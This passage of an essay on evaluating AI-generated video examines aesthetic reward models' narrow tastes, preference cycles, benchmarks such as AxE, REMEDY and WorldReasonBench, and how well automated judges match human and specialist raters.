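The algebra applies to video because it depends only on the options raters have, but the 31% figure does not, since it is a worst case for older models on text and rests on assumed human response sets. The method also assumes that everyone with the same response set makes forced choices in the same way, and it covers only separate options, not a sliding scale.

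The main lesson for video is that rating studies should offer a clearly defined tie option, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend. WorldJen's annotators had no tie button, so nobody can tell which of their votes were arbitrary. The option needs a clear definition because a rater could otherwise press "tie" for two clips she loves, two she dislikes, or two she can't compare.

### What a single score leaves out

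Even complete and accurate ratings lose information when a developer reduces them to one number. A clip that four raters score 3, 3, 3 and 3 has the same average as one that they score 1, 1, 5 and 5, even though all four found the first clip mediocre and two of them liked the second very much.

With comparisons, a single score may not even be able to reproduce the majority's choices. Suppose that one rater cares most about colour, another about movement and a third about composition, and that they rank three videos like this:

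| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 (colour) | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 (movement) | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 (composition) | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each pair has a clear two-to-one majority, but the majorities form a cycle. A scorer would have to satisfy

$$s_A > s_B > s_C > s_A,$$

which is impossible. Any single score gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, so a judge based on one can agree with the majority on at most two pairs out of three. No better training would fix this.

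Bradley–Terry scores do not show the cycle. Each video wins three of its six votes, so the model gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair. A reader of the scores would conclude that the raters were indifferent, although each has a definite order of preference. A separate scorer for each rater could represent these preferences perfectly.

If three people ranked three videos at random, the majority preferences would form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, 1 time in 18. Real tastes overlap, which should make cycles rarer, although strong disagreement about what matters could make them more common. A developer can look for cycles by fitting a Bradley–Terry model and comparing its predicted win rates with the actual votes on each pair.

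### Whose taste the scorers learned

The most detailed evidence on whose preferences aesthetic scorers reproduce comes from still images. This evidence is relevant to video partly because developers apply image scorers to video frames. VBench, for example, measures aesthetic quality with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores single images from 1 to 10. LAION, a non-profit, also used this predictor to filter the images that Stability AI used to train early versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

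In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the ratings behind the predictor. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography competition site, where each image had around 210 votes. Another 34% were AI-generated images that mostly had a single vote, and 50 volunteers supplied 87.4% of those votes. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining images. LAION's founder gave the three sets equal weight because the results suited his taste.

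Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, a common threshold for high quality. Almost all of these were paintings, prints or photographs by Western or Japanese artists, and none came from the departments of African, Islamic or Egyptian art. The medium probably explains part of the gap, because European sculpture and decorative arts had only one high score among 37,709 images.

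Differences between painters are harder to explain in this way. In a collection of mostly modern Western art, the predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic street scenes, but to only one of 762 works by Picasso. A scorer that places Cortès so far above Picasso would be hard to defend as a stand-in for Hume's critics. It may still be an accurate guide to what competition photographers and AI enthusiasts like, but it would be a mistake to treat their average taste as that of viewers in general.

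The predictor also discards disagreement between voters, because it learned only the average score for each image. Its largest source, the photography dataset, records the full distribution of votes, which showed that voters disagreed most about unconventional pictures, such as those that used techniques in new ways.

The training data for HPSv3, a 2025 reward model for images, was filtered to remove disagreement. Guo and colleagues report that annotators had to match professional artists' judgements at least 80% of the time to take part, and that the data included only pairs on which confidence between annotators exceeded 95%. Nearly nine in ten annotators were between 18 and 40. Such strict selection gives cleaner labels, and Hume might have approved of testing annotators against professional artists. But a model trained only on near-unanimous choices gets no examples of split opinion,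 so it can't learn when to expect it.

The wording of the question also affects how people rank images. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four face images. Participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image fidelity. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference ($p = 0.028$). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so some may have adjusted those ratings to fit their rankings.

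Whether this tendency is a bias depends on the question raters are asked. A rater may reasonably like a picture more because the face in it is attractive, but it is a mistake to let attractiveness affect a judgement of fidelity. A scorer trained on a mixture of both kinds of answer cannot separate preference from fidelity.

Mannering and colleagues edited one facial attribute at a time in 100 face images and scored the images with five preference models. For PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, "attractive" had the strongest correlation with the score of all 40 attributes, between 0.49 and 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30. This may be because its annotators' instructions put the least weight on personal taste, although the models differ in other ways too.

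### Images that are ugly on purpose

Guo and colleagues tested how reward models judge images when the prompt asks for something most people would find ugly. They took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model rewrite each one to request features such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Image generators made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten one. Reward models received both pictures with the rewritten prompt and had to pick the better match. A large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, supplied the reference answers, and its agreement with human ratings was strong (kappa 0.80).

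| Image model | Trained on human preferences? | Matches with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP measure how well an image matches a text, and developers built several of the preference models on top of them. Those models scored lower than the originals, which suggests that preference training weakened this ability. The high scores in the table are less impressive than they look, because a rule that always chose the deliberately ugly picture would have done about as well as CLIP-L. CLIP-L's accuracy and its F1 score, another measure in the same test, together imply that the reference favoured the ugly picture in about nine pairs out of ten. HPSv3's result is still striking, because the model usually chose the conventional picture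 against the prompt.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with emotions. They edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher only 19% of the time. For fear and sadness, the figures were 32% and 44%.

Optimising for such a score can override the request. Mannering and colleagues used the reward model HPSv2.1 to adjust the starting noise of image generators given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With PixArt-α, attractiveness as predicted by a separate model rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the HPSv2.1 score rose too. The change in attractiveness is also visible in the published examples.

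### A badly shot home video

Suppose a user asks for "a badly shot home video of a birthday party, dark and shaky, with the cake half out of frame". Clip A shows a steady, warmly lit party. Clip B is dark, shaky and badly framed.

The average preference depends on what raters see and what they are asked. People who watch the clips without the request would probably choose A, and people who judge how well each clip fits the request would probably choose B. If a study shows the request but asks only which clip is "better", a careful rater could defend either answer. The votes might then split evenly even if the raters have the same taste.

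Unlike most raters, a cinematographer may notice that the shake in clip B is too regular for a hand-held camera, and that a third clip looks much more like a real home video. Her skill helps her tell convincing bad camerawork from a poor imitation, but it gives her no special authority over how bad the user wants it to be. The user may want a fond imitation of her parents' tapes, or something almost unwatchable for a comedy sketch. It would be honest to report that 80% of raters chose B, but that figure doesn't show which of these the generator should make.

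The user's preference is the best standard here because she has said she doesn't want the usual one. A critic can still judge the craft, and when the user isn't available, a group of raters who have seen the request can check whether the clip fits it.

The nearest evidence on how judges would handle this request comes from real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure or similar features, and used an image generator to make a clean picture with the same content as each one. Although the prompt given to HPSv3 specified the unconventional style, it scored the clean pictures 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and 13.2 for analogue degradation, the look of old film and tape.

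Language models selected and captioned these photographs, which may have introduced some errors, but hardly enough to explain such gaps. A still photograph can't show camera shake, so the result isn't evidence of how a video judge would treat it. General models that follow instructions may do better than HPSv3. In the test on generated images, GPT-5-Chat matched the reference on 85.3% of pairs.

The judge also has to separate the flaws the user requested from any others. A birthday child with six fingers is a defect even when the video is supposed to look badly shot. A single aesthetic score would drop because of both the shaky camera and the extra finger, so training on it would remove both. For prompts like this one, a developer would do better to leave the general aesthetic score out of the reward and have the judge check whether the clip has the requested flaws and whether it has any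 others.

### What a developer can still check

An aesthetic judge can be inconsistent even when there is no correct answer. Its choice between two clips should stay the same when their order is swapped, and should usually be the same when it sees the pair again. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A under the same instructions, its choices don't fit any single ranking. Passing these tests shows only that the judge is consistent. For example, the LAION predictor gives an image the same score every time, even if its scores reflect a narrow taste.

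A stronger test is whether the judge can predict the choices of a named group. The claim has to be specific enough to test, such as "most wedding videographers in Brazil would choose this clip for a client" rather than "humans prefer this clip". The developer samples people from that group, gives them the same question and context as the judge, and uses pairs of clips that played no part in building or choosing the judge. She should also check how well the majority choice of the general public predicts the videographers' choices. If it predicts them as well as the judge does, the test gives no evidence that the judge has learned anything specific to videographers.

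The judge can also predict how far the group will disagree. Suppose that a share $q$ of the group chooses clip A and the judge predicts a share $p$. Let $Y$ be 1 if a randomly chosen member picks A and 0 otherwise. The expected squared error, known as the Brier score, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-Y)^2\right] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

When 70% of people choose A, a judge that predicts 70% has a mean squared error of 0.21, and one that predicts 100% has an error of 0.30. Both pick A as the winner and match 70% of individual votes, so percentage agreement can't show whether a judge's predictions reflect the minority taste.

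A judge is calibrated if, for example, clip A wins about 70% of the votes on the pairs for which the judge predicts 70%. But a calibrated judge can still fail to distinguish pairs with a clear favorite from pairs that divide raters. Suppose clip A wins 90% of the votes on half the pairs and 50% on the other half. A judge that predicts 70% every time is calibrated, but its average Brier score is 0.21, worse than the 0.17 of a judge that predicts 90% and 50% for the right pairs.

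Even a perfect forecast of votes doesn't show whether the 30% who chose B would also have accepted A. To find out, the developer can ask raters two questions about some of the pairs: which clip they would choose, and which clips they would accept (their "response set"). In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

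## Factual judgements that judges and raters may both get wrong

The question of whether a video shows proper chest compressions has a correct answer, but an untrained rater may not know it, and the automated judge may not either. If both accept a video of a rescuer pressing on the stomach, an audit that compares their answers will record perfect agreement, even though both are wrong.

The way to settle a factual question about a video depends on the subject. Measurements can show whether a falling ball speeds up as it should, and a recording can show what happened when someone pushed over a row of dominoes. A nurse can recognise a badly given injection, and old film can show how people danced the Mashed Potato in 1962. Sometimes nothing can settle the question, because the opening scene could continue in many ways.

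### Comparing a video with a recording

*AxE* gives a generator the first frame of a recording and a description of the action, then compares the generated video with what actually happened. Its 1,103 recordings include 939 of people handling everyday objects and 164 of simulated robots. The comparison works on lists of events:

1. A VLM, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, watches a video and drafts a list of events, each with a start time, an end time and a description. It also lists claims it can't yet confirm, such as whether a hand has left the frame.
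2. A segmentation program tracks the relevant object through the frames in question, and the VLM uses the result to revise its draft.
3. The same model compares the events in the generated video with those in the recording. Two events match if the time they share is at least half of the time they cover together, and if their descriptions report the same object, action, direction and outcome.

With $M$ matches between $N_r$ recorded and $N_g$ generated events, the score, called Fidelity, is

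$$100 \times \frac{2M}{N_r + N_g}.$$

Two matches between three recorded events and four generated events give a score of 57. The best of twenty generators, Wan 3.0, scored 13.01. Generators often placed an event at about the right time, but even for Wan 3.0, only 26% of the events that matched in time also had the right content.

People agreed with the model's matching decisions on 87% of 578 pairs of events, with a kappa of 0.72. This tests only the third step. The recording is ground truth, but the score depends on a VLM's description of it. Suppose a hand turns a cap clockwise in the recording and anticlockwise in the generated video, and the VLM describes both as "closes the bottle". The model would match the two events, and anyone comparing only the descriptions would agree, even though the cap turns the wrong way in the generated video.

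In a second test, people saw the recording and chose which of two generated videos was closer to it. The ranking of nine generators based on these choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by Fidelity. This is good evidence for the Fidelity ranking, but not for the event list of any single video.

A recording also shows only one way to carry out an instruction. If someone lifts a cup between seconds 2 and 4, and the generated hand lifts it between seconds 3 and 5, the events overlap for only one second out of three and don't count as a match. Some of the gap between 13 and 100 therefore probably comes from acceptable differences. Scoring a second real recording of the same task would show what score to expect from a faultless video.

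### Measuring motion

Some physical errors can be found by measuring the video itself, without a reference recording or a rater's opinion. An object dropped from rest falls a distance $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, so the distances it covers in successive equal intervals are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. Anyone can mark a ball's position in every sixth frame and check this ratio without knowing the ball's size. If the distances are all equal, the ball fell at constant speed and the video is wrong, even if it looks natural.

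The correct ratio is weaker evidence, because the ball could still pass through the floor. The test also assumes a fixed camera, a fall at a constant distance from it, and little air resistance, so a realistic video of a falling feather would fail.

People and objects in contact are harder to measure. *HumanScore* (Fang, Xiang and colleagues) checks generated human movement for violations of biomechanics. In *REMEDY*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare it with real footage. They gave five open generators 900 first frames from real medical demonstrations, covering twelve tasks such as injections, suturing and CPR. A program tracked the body in each generated video and its real counterpart, then compared the paths, joint angles and speeds to produce a score from 0 to 100 called PoseAct. Separately, six people ranked the generators' videos by clinical credibility, with the real demonstration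 for reference.

| Generator | PoseAct | Clinical credibility, human ranking (1–5) | Clinical technique, GPT-4o (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 43.99 | 4.58 | 2.78 |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | 44.65 | 3.29 | 1.88 |
| LTX-2.5 | 37.58 | 2.50 | 1.76 |
| LTX-2.3 | 32.62 | 2.63 | 1.42 |
| LTX-Video-2B | 44.77 | 1.75 | 1.37 |

LTX-Video-2B had the highest PoseAct score, but both the raters and GPT-4o ranked it last. The top three PoseAct scores were less than a point apart, so the measurement couldn't distinguish the most credible generator from the least credible one. PoseAct tracks whole-body movement, but a correct injection depends on the fingers and the needle. The program could also track the body in only 62% to 66% of clips.

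In *AxE*, PSNR, a standard measure of pixel difference from the recording, favoured videos with little movement. None of the supplementary measures, including PSNR, had a correlation above 0.44 with the human ranking.

Measurements may be more useful as evidence for a judge than as a replacement for one. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) combined signals measured in 439 videos with the verdicts of vision-language models, and agreement with people improved.

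### Asking a specialist

The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) describes a test in which reporters asked Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3 for nine specific dances each. Of the 36 videos, 35 showed someone dancing, but none showed the requested dance. A judge that only checked for a dancing person would have passed those 35.

In The Markup's *Generative AI is eating culture* (2026), reporters compared generated videos of popular dances with online videos and asked dancers about the cultural ones. Emily Clarke, who has performed the bird dance of the Cahuilla people since she was seven, said the skirts had ribbons but the songs and movements were completely wrong. Nadia Arambula, who teaches the folklórico style of Jalisco, found no proper footwork, posture or skirt movement. Emma Andre, a choreographer, noticed a ballet dancer rising onto the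 tips of her toes in soft shoes, which dancers do only in hard-toed shoes.

The Markup didn't show the videos to a comparison group, so we don't know how many of these errors non-dancers would have missed. But someone who has never seen a bird dance would have had no basis for noticing what Clarke objected to. Andre called one Veo clip "staggeringly lifelike", but it didn't show the movement the prompt named.

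Specialists can miss errors too. Knowing the dance helped Arambula recognise the wrong steps, but she said she had to stop the video to notice rendering errors, such as a head turning without the shoulders or part of a dress disappearing, and that she might miss them while scrolling.

Tan and colleagues had people review 450 of the generated medical videos and compared their scores with those of several automated judges. The table shows the average difference between two scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

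| Who is compared | Clinical technique | Biomechanics | Professionalism | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| GPT-4o with people | 1.22 | 1.71 | 1.60 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o with Qwen | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.34 | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o with Gemini | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.63 |

Two whole numbers picked at random from 1 to 5 differ by 1.6 on average, so several of these differences are large. On biomechanics, GPT-4o's ratings were much closer to Qwen's than to people's. A developer who checked GPT-4o only against Qwen would have overestimated how well it matched human raters. On instruction following, GPT-4o's ratings differed less from people's than people's ratings differed from one another.

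Agreement looks much higher on strict success, which requires every essential action and no critical failure. Human raters never disagreed on this verdict, and GPT-4o differed from them on two of the 450 videos. But Tan and colleagues don't report how many of the 450 passed, and high agreement is easy to reach when almost every video fails. For example, GPT-4o passed none of the CPR videos from four of the five generators.

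The paper also doesn't say whether the raters had clinical training. If they had none, the table measures how closely the judges match lay opinion about medicine. A surgeon might reject a video for a break in sterile technique that other raters accepted. Specialists can also disagree, so their judgements would need checking too, but nurses and surgeons would at least have knowledge that the other raters may lack.

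### Incomplete records and open futures

Historical questions can be answered only as far as the surviving evidence allows. *WorldReasonBench* includes a prompt about the traditional Egyptian treatment of the dead. Mummies and written accounts can show that embalmers removed organs, but they don't document every movement the embalmers made. A judge can mark a video wrong for contradicting this evidence, but not for inventing details that the evidence doesn't cover.

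No record could help with some prompts, because more than one outcome is possible. Another *WorldReasonBench* prompt shows a man noticing that a woman has dropped her wallet, with the question of what will happen next. He may return it or keep it, so a judge that counts either as a factual error is wrong. The judge can still count it as an error if the wallet turns into a phone.

*Ego2Act* (Irawan, Parlambang and colleagues, 2026) gives generators household goals that people can reach in several ways. In one task, a person packs a toothbrush and toothpaste. She can cap the tube before or after folding the brush, but both must be in the case before she closes it. The judge checks each necessary step without requiring a particular order. This works when the acceptable videos have something definite in common, which a prompt as open as "what will happen?" doesn't guarantee.

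### Turning plausibility into questions

*WorldReasonBench* replaces the question "is this plausible?" with five to seven narrower questions for each of its 436 cases. They ask what is visible, in what order things happen, whether details are right and what causes what. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and expected answers. Qwen3.5-27B then answers each question from the video without seeing the expected answer, and a separate call to a language model marks the answer right or wrong. The score is

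$$A^{0.8} \times D^{0.2},$$

where $A$ is accuracy on all questions and $D$ is accuracy on those about order and causes. The second term lowers the score of a video that begins and ends correctly but has an impossible middle. Seedance 2.0, the best generator, answered for 41.2% of the questions correctly and scored 39.8.

Across eleven generators, this score had a correlation of 0.955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.804 for a VLM judge that compared videos in pairs. That judge saw eight frames per video and ranked two versions of Sora 2 first and second, although people ranked them fifth and sixth. The 0.955 may be slightly too high, because no other exponent tried gave a higher correlation with the same ranking. Plain accuracy had a correlation of 0.927, so most of the improvement over the VLM judge came from the questions.

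The human ranking comes from WorldRewardBench, a companion set of 5,969 pairs. Fifteen trained annotators scored the videos, and the scores determined which video in each pair was better. This is how often judges picked the better one, leaving out ties:

| Judge | All pairs | Prompts with text, charts or other exact information |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with extended reasoning | 74.4% | 61.8% |
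| Qwen3.5-27B, with extended reasoning | 73.1% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.4% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 63.0% | 58.1% |

The pairwise judge's accuracy was 89.1% when the human scores were more than 1.5 points apart and 47.5% when they were at most half a point apart. The second figure casts some doubt on the benchmark's advice to use pairwise judging for close candidates.

*WorldReasonBench* calls these preferences expert, but the annotators' experience was in making or studying generated video. They had an hour of training and were not chosen for knowledge of physics or history. Their combined score also gives only 40% of the weight to whether the events are right, with 30% each for continuity and visual appeal. A correct but plain video with scores of 5, 3 and 3 therefore ties at 3.8 with a polished but largely wrong one with scores of 2, 5 and 5. A judge that always put correctness first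 would lose agreement with the human ratings on such pairs.

The answer key also contains errors. Two auditors checked about 300 questions and rejected 7.8%, mostly because the expected answer was ambiguous or another answer was equally plausible. They corrected or removed those questions, but the full benchmark has between about 2,200 and 3,050. If the sample was typical, some 150 to 210 of the unaudited questions are also faulty.

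### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the tester already knows whether a video has a defect, and what it is, because of how the video was made. The tester can erase an object, freeze a few seconds, play a clip backwards or submit real footage as if it were generated. Reversal creates a defect only for some motions. It makes milk flow back into a jug, which is impossible, but a swinging pendulum looks equally natural in both directions.

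Tests of automated judges should include changes that a judge ought to ignore. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) uses a simulator, so the true events are known. It varies either how the events look, which should not change the verdict, or what happens, which should change it.

In *SLVMEval*, Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of defect in long videos made by people, averaging 19 minutes. For example, they froze clips, mirrored them or moved them to the wrong place in the story. People identified the better video 84.7% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the defect. Automated systems, including judges running on GPT-5, did worse than people on nine of the ten kinds. However, Matsuda and colleagues kept only defects that crowd workers could clearly see after reading what to look for. The test therefore measures whether judges catch defects that people notice, and a judge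 that passes it may still miss everything that people miss.

*VibeVideoBench* planted ten defects in 30 videos without telling its judge. The judge detected broken pictures but not sound delayed by 0.5 or 1.5 seconds. In a control, re-encoding a video without adding a defect raised its score by 0.12 on average, so a drop of that size after a planted defect would mean little.

Clean videos matter just as much as defective ones. *GTASA* (2026) asked three models whether 94 videos were valid, using only videos on which all the annotators had agreed. The counts below follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall:

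| Judge | Accuracy | Valid videos rejected | Invalid videos accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 56.4% | 40 of 45 | 1 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.4% | 8 of 45 | 33 of 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.3% | 6 of 45 | 36 of 49 |

None of the three models is clearly better than guessing, but they err in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 Pro rejected nearly everything, so it would have looked almost perfect on a test containing only defective videos. Gemini and Claude tended to assume that generated videos were plausible, as *PhyDetEx* (2025) had found vision-language models tend to do. *TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a balanced test of 150 real and 150 generated videos.

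Irawan and colleagues went further and filmed people both succeeding and failing at each of their 110 tasks, three times each. Real successes should score near 100. The human scores in the table cover 25 of the tasks:

| Videos | People | Ego2ActJudge | VideoScore model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 100.0 | 95.4 | 87.5 |
| Real failures | 73.4 | 70.1 | 88.2 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 64.0 | 83.3 | 92.2 |
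| MiniMax-H3 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 98.2 |
| Wan 2.7 | 44.3 | 71.4 | 95.8 |

VideoScore scored real footage of successes below real footage of failures, and below the videos of all six generators in the study. Ego2ActJudge, which runs on Gemini 3.7 Flash, came within five points of the human scores on both kinds of real footage, but it overrated Wan 2.7 by 27 points. Close agreement with human raters on real footage therefore doesn't prove that a judge works on generated video.

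Much of the discrepancy comes from physical plausibility. Real footage of a failure, such as a person not packing a toothbrush, still obeys the laws of physics, and annotators gave the real failures 94.1 on this measure. They gave Wan 2.7 a score of 41.4, while the judge gave it 80.5. Real footage could not have revealed this weakness in the judge because it contains no impossible events.

Planted defects have a similar limit, because freezing a clip or erasing a cup leaves different traces from a hand that gradually merges with the cup. A known-answer test can therefore expose a bad judge, but passing it doesn't prove that a judge is good. Testers can make the test harder by adding failures from current generators that a measurement or a specialist has confirmed, but the next generator may fail in some new way.

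### Helping people check what they could not judge alone

Untrained people can answer some specialist questions when the judgement is broken into small claims. For example, the *REMEDY* checklists cover whether the chest visibly sinks under the rescuer's hands, and whether a needle passes through the tissue or hovers above it. GPT-4o also has to name the frames that support each verdict, so an auditor can go straight to them.

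*Benchmarking Scientific Understanding and Reasoning for Video Generation using VideoScience-Bench* (2025) gives its judge a checklist, the expected phenomenon, key frames and measurements. A human auditor could use all of these too. Specific questions seem to help models. When *PhysicsLENS* asked about physics errors instead of general plausibility, eight of ten models became better at identifying implausible videos. This result doesn't show whether people would improve as much.

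Writing the checklist still takes specialist knowledge. An untrained rater can see that a rescuer's hands are too high on the chest if the list mentions hand position, but otherwise has no reason to object. A specialist therefore needs to approve the list and watch some videos without it, to find errors it doesn't cover.

Errors on individual claims also add up. Suppose a video must satisfy eight claims and a rater checks each with 95% accuracy. If her errors are independent, a correct video passes all eight checks only 66% of the time ($0.95^8$). With three raters and a majority vote on each claim, this rises to 94%. The gain is smaller if the raters misunderstand the same claim.

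The answers should also come from the video itself. *PhysVidBench* (2025) adopted small questions after a trained scorer gave plausible and impossible clips the same marks. But a model answers those questions from captions of the video, so an event missing from the captions counts as absent. An auditor who reads the same captions would make the same mistake.

Reference footage helps most when the correct action has a recognisable form. Someone who doesn't know the Macarena can watch it once and see that a generated dancer is doing something else. With only one reference, though, a rater may reject a correct variation. Showing the three successful recordings that Irawan and colleagues collected for each task would make that less likely. Raters also need to be able to pause the video and step through its frames. As in any audit, they should answer before they see the judge's verdict or explanation.

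These aids should let people audit claims that depend on visible facts, provided a specialist has said which facts matter. They are less promising for judging overall technique, where a surgeon may notice a problem that nobody listed. There is little direct evidence, because neither Tan and colleagues nor The Markup had the same people judge videos with and without help.

A proper test would randomly assign untrained people to watch videos unaided, with a checklist, or with a checklist plus references and frame controls. Specialists or measurements would supply the correct answers. The sample should include videos on which the judge is wrong but gives a convincing explanation, because the audit is meant to catch those errors. In the meantime, specialists can review a random sample of the assisted ratings, and a developer can use those reviews to correct the average rating, as in an ordinary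 audit.
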